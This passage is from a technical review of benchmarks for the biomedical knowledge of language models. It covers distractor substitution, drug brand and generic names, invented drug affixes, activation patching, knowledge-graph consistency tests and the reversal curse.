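| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Tries | Random | Near (n < 0) | Far (n > 0) |
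|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl, MedMCQA diseases | 26.1% | 1 | 23.8% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| Flan-T5-xl, MedMCQA diseases | 26.1% | 8 | 47.1% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MedQA diseases | 45.3% | 1 | 8.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2, MedQA diseases | 77.1% | 1 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| MedAlpaca-7B, MedQA diseases | 49.8% | 1 | 8.4% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B, MedQA diseases | 44.1% | 1 | 16.9% | 21.5% | 18.7% |

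Flan-T5-xl had the highest rates, but it was a poor subject for this test because its accuracy of 26.1% was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, about 94% of Flan-T5-xl's correct answers on these questions were lucky, and losing them is not a sign of fragile knowledge. On the same assumption, only about 10% of the correct answers from JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, were lucky, so luck can't account for all of the 18.5% that it lost to near substitutes.

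Some questions were much more vulnerable than others. If each random substitute had a 23.8% chance of overturning any correct answer from Flan-T5-xl, eight tries would overturn 89% of them. The actual figure was 47.1%, so many answers must have stayed correct under nearly every substitute. Small differences between methods call for caution, because Xian and colleagues tuned n to find high success rates and random sampling has nothing to tune. GPT-3.5's 8.8% with far substitutes is therefore no real improvement on the 8.6% from random sampling.

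### Near and far substitutes

Near substitutes usually did more damage than far ones, probably because they are hard to tell apart from the correct answer. Far substitutes seem to work through obscurity, and the same few names succeeded on many questions. Xian and colleagues measured this with the Gini-Simpson index,

$$\eta = 1 - \sum_j q_j^2$$

where q_j is the share of successful attacks that used name j. The index would be 0 if one name accounted for every success and 0.9 if ten names accounted for a tenth each. It dropped markedly at large positive values of n. Names that kept recurring included N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive substance for medical imaging. This narrow choice may explain why far substitutes lost most of their advantage over eight tries, since later draws came from the same region as the ones that had already failed.

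Near substitutes are a problem when they are partly correct. Xian and colleagues mention an attack that succeeded by offering "diabetes" as a wrong option when the correct answer was type 2 diabetes. The correct answer is more specific, but a patient with type 2 diabetes does have diabetes. The parathyroid example has a similar flaw. The woman with the headache also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer, but choosing the hormone would have some basis.

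A tester can use a graph to reject some bad substitutes automatically. For example, in a question about what treats venous thrombosis, any drug with a "treats" triple for that disease is unsuitable as a wrong option. An incomplete graph will miss some drugs that also treat it, so someone with medical training should read at least the successful attacks.

It also helps to record which option the model switched to. In another example, a 73-year-old man has chest pain on exertion, and the correct option is metoprolol and a statin. The attack replaced metoprolol with N-acetylglucosamine in a different option, and Flan-T5-large switched to amlodipine and a statin, which the attack had not changed. The model didn't choose the option containing the substitute, so the switch can't be explained by the substitute being a better answer.

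Even so, the switch may reflect a weakness in multiple-choice questions more than in medical knowledge. Originally, metoprolol, amlodipine and the statin each appeared in two options. After the change, metoprolol appeared in only one. A guesser who favours the option that shares most with the others would have found the two statin options tied before the change and picked the one with amlodipine afterwards.

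Xian and colleagues used the same question to examine Shapley values, which estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to an answer by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other pieces. The piece with the highest value generally matched the option the model chose, both before and after an attack. When an attack made the answer wrong, the explanation therefore supported the wrong answer, although the patient's details and the correct option hadn't changed. They describe this as manipulating the explanation, but an accurate explanation of a wrong choice should support that choice, so the method may have been working properly. Even so, a doctor who relied on the explanation would get no warning of the error.

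### Size and newer models

Larger general models tended to be more robust, but the medical models didn't follow this pattern. Palmyra-Med-20B has about three times as many parameters as MedAlpaca-7B and lost more of its correct answers on MedQA diseases. This is weak evidence that size itself reduces robustness, because the two models had different training and Xian and colleagues ran the larger one at reduced numerical precision to save time. The order reversed on MedMCQA drug questions, where near substitutes overturned 13.8% of Palmyra's answers and 16.2% of MedAlpaca's. Palmyra was far more accurate on those questions to begin with (61.4% against 44.8%), so knowledge of the material may matter more than size.

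All these models are now old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Tests from 2025 and 2026 include newer models but change the questions in other ways. The audit in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* changes questions so that a different answer becomes correct, for instance by negating an answer or inverting the question. A model that has memorised the original answer fails such a test, but it could pass one that changes only a wrong option. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual medical benchmark, lists entity swaps, negation, misspelt medical terms and switches between languages among its attacks.

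*CLEAR* (2026) varied the number of wrong options. Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters answered 75.4% of MedQA questions correctly with one wrong option and 56.3% with four. Much of that fall is due to chance, since blind guessing would score 50% with one wrong option and 20% with four. After a correction for guessing, this newer model's score still fell, but only from about 51% to 45%.

### Replacing the subject of a research paper

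Entity substitution can also show whether a model relies on the wrong part of a text. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that uses the abstract and other details of a medical paper to label it by type, such as a case report or randomised controlled trial. A paper's type doesn't depend on the disease it concerns, so changing the disease should not change the label.

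Ming and colleagues used UMLS to replace entities in two ways. Synonym substitution uses another name for the same entity, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". Concept substitution uses a different entity of the same type, such as an advanced bladder cancer, and it harmed the classifier more. In the hardest test, they replaced every eligible entity and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random, and 25.41% of the classifier's initially correct labels became wrong. This figure includes the effect of the random edits, so it overstates the effect of replacing entities alone.

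They tried two remedies during training. In masking, they replaced the entities in half of the training papers with markers of their types, so that the name of a disease became simply "disorder". In adversarial training, a second classifier tried to work out a paper's topic from the main model's internal representation, and the main model learned to make this difficult. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall:

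| Training | F1, original papers | F1, altered papers | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.55% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.31% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% |

Masking produced almost all of the gain in robustness, without lowering the F1 score on the original papers. The benefit was greatest for randomised trials in humans, where the fall in F1 shrank from 0.192 to 0.101. But masking every training paper instead of half of them lowered F1 to 0.661 on the original papers and 0.591 on the altered ones. Masking also widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on altered papers, from 0.166 to 0.183.

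The remedy works because the type of study doesn't depend on the disease. It wouldn't suit a model that has to answer "What class of drug is warfarin?", because that question can't be answered without the drug's name.

### Brand names and generic names

An alias test changes an entity's name but not the entity itself. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RABBITS, a dataset that replaces generic drug names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Patients often use brand names, and models adapt their answers to this. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, when models mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft in 16.5% of responses to clinicians and 35.3% of responses to patients.

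Swapping the names took much more work than looking up pairs. Gallifant and colleagues began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names. They removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and swapped the remaining names automatically. Two physicians then found many faulty swaps. Some brands contained several drugs when the question concerned only one, others were veterinary products, and a question about an intravenous drip could end up naming a brand of skin cream. Names such as insulin and calcium caused errors because they also refer to substances in the body.

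After further checks by language models and a physician, 525 pairs remained. The final dataset has 378 of the 1,271 MedQA test questions and 348 of the 4,180 from MedMCQA. A tester who uses aliases from a graph without such checks will probably mistake some bad questions for failures of the model.

Of 23 models, 21 scored lower with brand names, and the average loss was about 4 percentage points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, a loss of 21 questions out of 726. Gallifant and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, so a reader can't apply McNemar's test.

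Some of the results for commercial models also look wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 96.3% on the original MedQA questions, ahead of GPT-4o, but Xian and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 at about 44% to 45% on their questions. Different questions and prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The results for the open models are more believable.

Ignorance of the brand names doesn't seem to be the main cause. Gallifant and colleagues also asked the models to match brand and generic names in multiple-choice questions, and the larger models got more than 97% right. But recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it in the middle of a clinical case, so the models may have known that two names meant the same drug without using that knowledge. *When helpfulness backfires* reused the RABBITS pairs and similarly found that models often went along with illogical requests even when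 they knew enough to recognise the flaw.

### Whether contamination explains the gap

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the exam questions. Training data sometimes includes test questions, which is called benchmark contamination. This could produce such a result, because a new drug name would break the match with the memorised text. The team searched Dolma, a public training corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for eight-token sequences from each benchmark. By this measure, 99.21% of the MedQA test set and 34.13% of the MedMCQA set were contaminated.

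The pattern of losses doesn't fit this explanation well. If memorised wording were the cause, new names should lower scores more on MedQA, the more contaminated benchmark, but the larger drops were on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues say that contamination "likely explains" this difference and cite OLMo-1.7-7B, whose training text came only from Dolma. It lost about 3 points on MedMCQA and nothing on MedQA. But its MedQA score was only 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the score had little room to fall and the model doesn't appear to have memorised the answers.

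A simpler explanation for the difference is that MedQA's questions are longer. Its case descriptions contain many clues besides the drug's name, whereas a short MedMCQA question may depend entirely on the name. Longer questions also contain more eight-token sequences that could match other text by coincidence, such as a standard description of a patient's age and symptoms.

The best evidence for memorisation comes from models with extra medical training. A version of Llama-3-8B from the top of a medical leaderboard scored 85% on the original questions and 70% with brand names, a drop of 15 points compared with 7 for the basic model. The larger drop may mean that it had learned the benchmark's wording. But its score with brand names was still well above the basic model's 53%, so some of what it learned carried over.

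Brand names may be harder simply because they are rarer. In Dolma, the median generic name in the study occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* found a similar disadvantage for brand names in a task unrelated to exam questions. It tested two small specialised models. On an external test set, the odds of judging a brand name correctly were about half those for a generic name with one model and about a third with the other, after adjusting for name length. On another set, the difference was slight for one model and absent for the other.

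Swapping in the opposite direction, from brand names to generic ones, would help to separate the two explanations. It should also lower scores if memorisation is the cause, but raise them if rarity is. RABBITS has only 29 such swaps across both benchmarks, too few to show which explanation is right. A set of newly written questions, each with a brand version and a generic version, would be a better test because no model could have memorised them. On the present evidence, rarity looks like the stronger explanation for the basic models, and memorisation seems to add to the problem in some of the fine-tuned ones.

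### Names that suggest the wrong ingredients

Some names mislead because they seem to describe what they refer to. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 220 traditional Chinese medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, and one product whose name suggests heart and brain health consists entirely of tea leaves.

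When Li and colleagues asked for the ingredients of each medicine, every model got most of the lists wrong. Some models took the name literally or listed only the ingredient in the name. BianCang, a model for traditional Chinese medicine, gave saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which contain nine others. The models also listed common herbs too often. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but one version of BianCang listed it for 153.

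In another test, the models had to say whether a given list of ingredients was correct. Half of the lists were correct, and in the other half Li and colleagues had replaced 50% of the ingredients. Four models answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored highest, with 70.9%, but it was heavily biased towards "no", rejecting all 110 incorrect lists and 64 of the 110 correct ones.

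Giving one of the models that always answered yes relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia raised its score to 82.3%. Li and colleagues then report no obvious bias, but their figures imply that the model still accepted 39 of the 110 false lists, along with every true one. The answer key came from the same pharmacopoeia, so the remaining errors came from failing to find the right entry or misreading it.

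Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on names. Their examples make this plausible, but they never changed a medicine's name while keeping its ingredients the same, so they couldn't measure how much the name contributed. The models' overuse of liquorice instead suggests that they default to common ingredients regardless of the medicine's name.

### Invented drug names

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, ran a controlled test of this kind using the parts of drug names. The World Health Organization standardises many affixes, mostly endings, to show what class a drug belongs to. Drugs ending in "-cillin", for example, are penicillin antibiotics. Mo and colleagues started from 655 affixes in a list by the American Medical Association, left out two irregular cases, and made three names for each:

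| Kind of name | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Existing drug | ampicillin |
| Fake | Invented stem and real affix | dimicillin |
| Nonce | Invented stem and invented affix | dimiglimto |

They searched Google for the exact spelling of each fake name to make sure it didn't already belong to a drug, but a fake name could still resemble a typo for a real one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) was stricter and removed any invented drug name within one or two characters of a real one. That rule is worth copying, because a model that reads a near-misspelling as the real drug may have understood the user correctly.

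Ten models answered two kinds of question. The multiple-choice version asked what the drug was and offered the definition that matched the affix, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug". The open version asked whether the drug was effective for a particular condition, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the answering model treated the drug as real. The judge agreed with human labels in 92.3% of 300 cases.

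The models accepted fake names more readily than nonce names, which shows that a real affix is enough to influence the answer. In the multiple-choice version, larger models such as Llama-3.1-70B and the Gemini models (including Gemini-3-Flash, one of the newer models tested) followed the affix more than smaller ones did. In the open version, some medical models did worst. Meditron3-7B, for example, treated real, fake and even nonce names as medicines at similar rates. Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious, but they also rejected a few more real drugs. Mo and colleagues also cite *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models have mistaken Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

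Inferring a drug's class from an affix is often reasonable, though. Affixes are meant to indicate class, and a pharmacist who saw "dimicillin" would also suspect a penicillin. A model can't distinguish an invented name from the name of a drug launched after its training, so stating that dimicillin doesn't exist would be overconfident. A good response would say that the name is unfamiliar, mention what the ending suggests, and ask the user to check the spelling.

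Neither version of the test gives proper credit for such a response. The multiple-choice version has no option for it, and in the other version the judge must count any discussion of the drug in a medical context as treating it as real. This probably made little difference for Gemini-3-Flash, because only 1.8% of its responses that accepted a fake drug expressed any uncertainty. The share was 33.6% for Meditron3-7B and 27.1% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, so their acceptance rates may include some sensible guesses.

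### Separating the affix from the rest of the name

Mo and colleagues then asked how much of a model's apparent knowledge of real drugs comes from the affix. For each drug they compared four versions of the name. RR has the real stem and real affix, NR has an invented stem and the real affix, RN has the real stem and an invented affix, and NN has neither. They made ten sets of invented parts for each drug and recorded the probability p that the model gave to the correct definition, or to "yes" in the open version. The total signal is p_RR − p_NN, the difference between the real name and complete nonsense. Three scores divide it up:

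$$\text{Affix} = \frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}} \qquad \text{Stem} = \frac{p_{RN}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

$$\text{Holistic} = \frac{p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

The holistic score measures the gain that occurs only when the correct stem and affix appear together, and the three scores add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.90 with the real name, 0.70 with only the affix, 0.20 with only the stem and 0.10 with a nonsense name. The total signal is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug would come from the ending of its name. The other two scores are 0.125 each.

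Each score is an average over the ten sets. Mo and colleagues put a drug in the "no signal" category if the average total signal minus its standard deviation was 0.1 or less. They assigned each remaining drug to its highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and otherwise called it mixed. The counts for the 653 drugs, with the multiple-choice version first and the open version second, were:

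| Category | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Meditron3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 115 / 172 | 157 / 187 | 152 / 97 |
| Affix | 120 / 80 | 206 / 110 | 204 / 39 |
| Stem | 11 / 34 | 9 / 60 | 9 / 23 |
| Mixed | 23 / 33 | 31 / 38 | 46 / 20 |
| No signal | 384 / 334 | 250 / 258 | 242 / 474 |

The open version is about treating a condition. Answering it takes more than knowing the drug's class, and the answers depended on the affix for fewer drugs. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an article by the institute that develops OLMo, reports that OLMo's answers were driven by the affix for 12% to 18% of drugs and showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59%.

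The second of those ranges needs careful interpretation. In the multiple-choice version, the definition OLMo favoured most often was right for only 23.8% of its no-signal drugs, about what guessing would give, so ignorance is a fair explanation. But a model that accepts every name also produces no signal. Meditron3-7B has 474 no-signal drugs in the open version because it said "yes" to nearly everything. The rule is also strict, since a drug with an average signal of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would count as having no signal. The list has one drug for each affix, so it includes many that patients rarely take. OLMo's training data didn't mention 37 of them.

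Ai2 adds that the rarer a drug was in the training data, the more OLMo's answers appeared to depend on its affix. The correlation was weak in the multiple-choice version (−0.21) and not significant in the open version (−0.06).

The models rarely mentioned the affix when they explained their choices. Mo and colleagues asked three models for explanations on 70 real drugs whose affix scores were dominant. OLMo chose the matching definition 56 times but mentioned the affix in only three of those explanations. With fake versions of the same names, it chose the matching definition 26 times and mentioned the affix in 12. A tester therefore can't rely on explanations to tell whether a model used this shortcut, especially for real drugs.

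### Where the affix takes effect

To find where the affix influences the answer, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers, or activations, for every token. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a name with a real affix, such as dimicillin, and save the activations.
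2. Run it on the matching nonsense name, such as dimiglimto, but replace the activation for one token at one layer with the saved one.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the answer that matches the affix, and repeat for every layer and token.

A large rise means that the copied activation carries affix information that the model uses. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. The model seems to infer a class from the affix in the early layers and pass it to the position where it produces the answer. Copying the effect of a real stem made much less difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

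A further experiment supports this location. Mo and colleagues trained a single direction in the activations at layer 8 that made OLMo more or less likely to follow the affix. Pushing the activations one way changed the answer from the matching definition to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases where OLMo had strongly favoured the definition, and pushing them the other way made the reverse change in 76% of the cases where it had strongly favoured "non-existent drug". A random direction had almost no effect.

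The patching results come from 168 cases in which all four versions of a name had the same number of tokens and the real name produced a clear signal. They show how the shortcut works when it occurs in two small models, but they can't show how often it occurs in larger ones.

The shortcut does the most harm when a drug differs from others with the same ending. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, so the model gave more weight to the ending on an invented stem than to the complete real name. OLMo also attributed trial results from other "-ciclib" drugs to seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. A question about a drug's class would miss many errors of this kind, because the affix alone may be enough to answer it. A tester can check knowledge of the drug itself by asking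 about a fact on which two drugs with the same affix differ.

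## Testing relations: inverses, hierarchies, negation and rewording

A tester can keep the entities in a question and change how the question connects them. One stored triple then yields several questions whose answers depend on each other. If warfarin belongs to the class of vitamin K antagonists, that class must include warfarin, and the statement that warfarin isn't a vitamin K antagonist must be false. A model that accepts the first claim and rejects the second contradicts itself, and a tester can detect this without an answer key. These tests change only the question. Corrupting the relations in a graph given to the model is a separate kind of test.

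### Five tests on the warfarin graph

Four of the five tests below use the triple (warfarin, belongs to class, vitamin K antagonists). One of these, the two-step test, also uses (vitamin K antagonists, subclass of, antithrombotic agents). "Belongs to class" isn't symmetric, so the symmetric test uses (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin) instead. The last column shows the answers of an imaginary model that has already answered plain questions about all three triples correctly.

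| Test | Question | Expected answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Do the vitamin K antagonists include warfarin? | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric form | Does aspirin interact with warfarin? | Yes | Yes |
| Two steps up the hierarchy | Is warfarin an antithrombotic agent? | Yes | No |
| Negation | Is it false that warfarin belongs to the vitamin K antagonists? | No | Yes |
| Reworded relation | Is warfarin a type of vitamin K antagonist? | Yes | Yes |

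Three of the five answers fit what the model has already accepted, so its consistency score is 60%. Under an all-or-nothing rule it would score zero. A model that guessed would average 50% on the first measure but get all five right only once in 32 attempts on average. A model that always answered "yes" would score 80%, so a real test needs more questions like "Is every vitamin K antagonist a form of warfarin?", where the answer is "no" because the class also contains acenocoumarol.

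The plain questions are needed to check whether the model's answers are consistent. If it had answered "no" when asked whether vitamin K antagonists are antithrombotic agents, its "no" to the two-step question would be false but consistent.

### Equivalent questions from a general graph

Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay (2024) automated this kind of test in *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* with a tool called KonTest, which uses Wikidata to cover places and music. For places, they started from the ten countries with the highest GDP per person and followed the graph down to smaller administrative areas. For music, they went from 200 popular acts to their albums and songs. They then picked 50 end points at random in each domain and kept the path from each one to the top (for example, Kinawley, Ulster, Ireland).

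For every pair of entities on a path, KonTest fills in two templates to make two yes-or-no questions with the same meaning. The templates depend only on the relation, so two of them were enough for 6,730 tests about places. The tool checks the answers in two ways:

- *The metamorphic check* compares answers to equivalent questions. There are five comparisons for each pair of entities, covering questions in separate conversations, questions in the same conversation, and one setting against the other.
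- *The ontological check* looks for broken chains. GPT-3.5 accepted that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, but denied that Kinawley is in Ireland.

Rajan and colleagues tested Falcon, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Of 9,979 tests with usable answers, 1,917 (19.2%) exposed an error. The rate was 21.0% for the metamorphic check and 8.9% for the ontological check. The ontological rate is lower partly because a model can fail this check only after accepting both links in a chain. By model, the combined rates work out at 12.8% for Gemini, 16.1% for Falcon, 23.3% for GPT-3.5 and 24.8% for Llama 2. All four models date from 2023, so these scores are out of date, but the method still works on any model.

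The correct answer to every question in the test was "yes", which distorts the other results. Rajan and colleagues define a model's knowledge gap as the share of relations that it denies under both wordings. The average gap was 16.5%. For places, Falcon had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but they attribute this to its tendency to answer "yes" to anything. Wording also made a large difference. Llama 2 denied 12.9% of place relations with one template and 47.3% with the other.

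They then tried to close the gap by letting the four models vote. A model earns 5 − x points for each relation on which it made x metamorphic errors, and its share of all the points becomes the weight of its vote:

$$W_i = \frac{\text{Score}_i}{\sum_j \text{Score}_j}$$

If the "yes" votes carry more than half the total weight, the group's answer is "yes". Across three wordings of 356 relations, the models wrongly denied 274 on average. The weighted vote reduced this by 32.48% to 185, whereas a simple majority vote raised it to 323.

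This repair is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer was always "yes". The published error counts imply weights of roughly 0.23 to 0.27, so any three models outvote the fourth, and the weighted vote can differ from a simple majority only when the models split two against two. The simple majority apparently treated those ties as "no", so turning some of them into "yes" was bound to help. A program that always answered "yes" would have closed the gap completely. The weighted vote needs to be tested on false statements before anyone relies on it.

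Rajan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5 could replace parts of their tool. The model wrote test questions about as well as the templates did, but it recovered only 68% of the relations in the places graph. When it looked for broken chains in other models' answers, 63.7% of its reports were false alarms.

### Logical variants of medical facts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery*, added false statements and more varied sentences. Their framework, PretexEval, writes a triple as a logical predicate R(h, t) and transforms it in three ways. Inversion rewrites "drug A may treat disease B" so that the disease comes first. Instantiation applies the fact to a patient who has the disease. Negation produces "drug A cannot treat disease B", which must be false if the original is true. Using or omitting each transformation gives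 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants, including the original. A template turns each variant into a sentence, and Llama-3-70B rewrites it to read more naturally.

If a language model is simply asked for eight versions of a fact, the versions tend to differ more in vocabulary than in structure, and some change the fact. Working from the predicate guards against these problems.

The team took triples from two medical knowledge bases. MedLAMA has 39,053 triples and 19 relations among diseases, genes, tissues and other entities, while DiseK has 24,413 triples about 1,000 common diseases. For each true triple, the team made a false one by replacing the tail with a random entity. Twelve models judged whether the statements were true, and all did worse on the variants than on plain template sentences. The table gives accuracy for five of the models; guessing would score 50%.

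| Model | MedLAMA, plain | MedLAMA, variants | DiseK, plain | DiseK, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.6% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 70.9% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 81.8% | 70.0% | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.4% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 52.8% |

To save money, the team tested GPT-4o on only 200 triples from each knowledge base, so its figures are less precise than the others.

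These scores are averages over all the statements. Zhou and colleagues also use joint accuracy, which counts a fact as correct only if the model gets all eight of its variants right. GPT-4o averages 81.7% on MedLAMA. Its joint accuracy would be about 20% if its errors were independent, but 81.7% if it got either all or none of each fact's variants right.

Not every transformation preserves the meaning. Zhou and colleagues illustrate instantiation by turning "drug A may treat disease B" into a statement that the drug may cure a patient with the disease. Warfarin treats venous thrombosis by stopping clots from growing and new ones from forming, but it doesn't dissolve an existing clot. A model could reasonably accept "treats" and reject "may cure", but the test would count this as an error. A clinician should therefore read each template before a program applies it to thousands of triples.

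### Hierarchies of concepts

Class hierarchies allow longer chains of inference. Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, a study from IBM, used hierarchies from eight areas of Wikidata, including medical occupations, financial products, software and music genres. They test five properties:

- *Edges:* a surgeon is a medical specialist.
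- *Negated edges:* a surgeon is not a hypnotherapist.
- *Strict inclusion:* not every medical specialist is a surgeon.
- *Transitivity:* a paediatric surgeon is a surgeon and a surgeon is a medical specialist, so a paediatric surgeon is a medical specialist.
- *Property inheritance:* if surgeons work in surgery, so do paediatric surgeons.

The questions come in clusters, usually of four paraphrases, which should all get the same answer. The result is consistent agreement if all the model's answers match the graph, consistent disagreement if they all contradict it, and an inconsistency if they mix yes and no. This separates consistent disagreement with the graph from answers that change with the wording.

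The benchmark has about 30,000 questions, and the 11 models came from the DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral families. The models gave inconsistent answers on roughly 10% of clusters and consistent answers that contradicted the graph on about 2%. In most of those contradictions, the models answered that an edge in the graph was false. Neither larger nor newer models were clearly more consistent.

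The IBM method scores chains more strictly than KonTest does. Suppose a model answers yes to whether warfarin is a vitamin K antagonist, but no to whether vitamin K antagonists are antithrombotic agents and no to whether warfarin is an antithrombotic agent. KonTest would find no broken chain, but the IBM method would record an inconsistency because the answers mix yes and no, even though they are logically compatible. As with worst-case scores, larger clusters of questions also have more chances to fail. Music genres were the least consistent area and had the largest clusters, with an average of 6.09 questions.

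An earlier study by the same group, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, measured what happens when the model also receives facts from the graph. They tested nine open models on 119 clusters about medical specialists, then added statements such as "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon" to the prompt and tested them again. The share of inconsistent clusters fell for every model. Three of the results were:

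| Model | Edges (96 clusters) | Chains (12) | Inherited properties (11) | All (119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 40.6% → 10.4% | 16.7% → 25.0% | 36.4% → 27.3% | 41.2% → 14.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 22.9% → 10.4% | 16.7% → 0% | 45.5% → 9.1% | 26.9% → 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.2% → 6.3% | 25.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% | 9.2% → 5.0% |

The added statements covered the facts that the models had missed, so they nearly gave the models the answers. Even so, between 5% and 14% of clusters remained inconsistent. In a smaller test about home equity loans, the same treatment made five of the nine models slightly worse, by two to five clusters out of 84. According to the 2024 study, these differences are probably not significant, but they are a reason to test a system again after adding a graph to it.

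Errors about a hierarchy also affect how models apply practical rules. The 2024 study gave the models policies such as "Only surgeons are required to work no more than four days per week" and asked whether each applied to various specialists. Even the best model gave a mix of right and wrong answers in four of the ten scenarios.

### The reversal curse

Most of the questions in these tests name both entities, so a model only has to recognise a fact. "Which drug is sold as Coumadin?" is harder than "Is Coumadin a brand of warfarin?", because the model has to produce the missing name. Open questions like this expose the reversal curse, the best-known failure on inverse relations.

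Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about them. Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions in both directions:

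| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. For facts that put the name first, the model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of having learned the reverse fact even weakly. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

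In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent for 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

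The usual explanation is that these models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a text x with L tokens is

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises the probability of the film given her name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this training doesn't directly reinforce the prediction of her name from the film. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training step may add information about the film to the model's representation of Daphne, but that nothing requires it to add information about her to the representation of the film.

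*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer model trained in one direction only gives every candidate name the same score on the reverse question.

### Limits and remedies

The curse affects facts stored in a model's weights. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the prompt instead, models could infer "B is A". A KG-RAG system can therefore avoid the problem if its search can follow an edge backwards from Coumadin to warfarin. Common facts are also less vulnerable because ordinary text states them in both orders, so a test that covers only well-known drugs will probably miss the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare.

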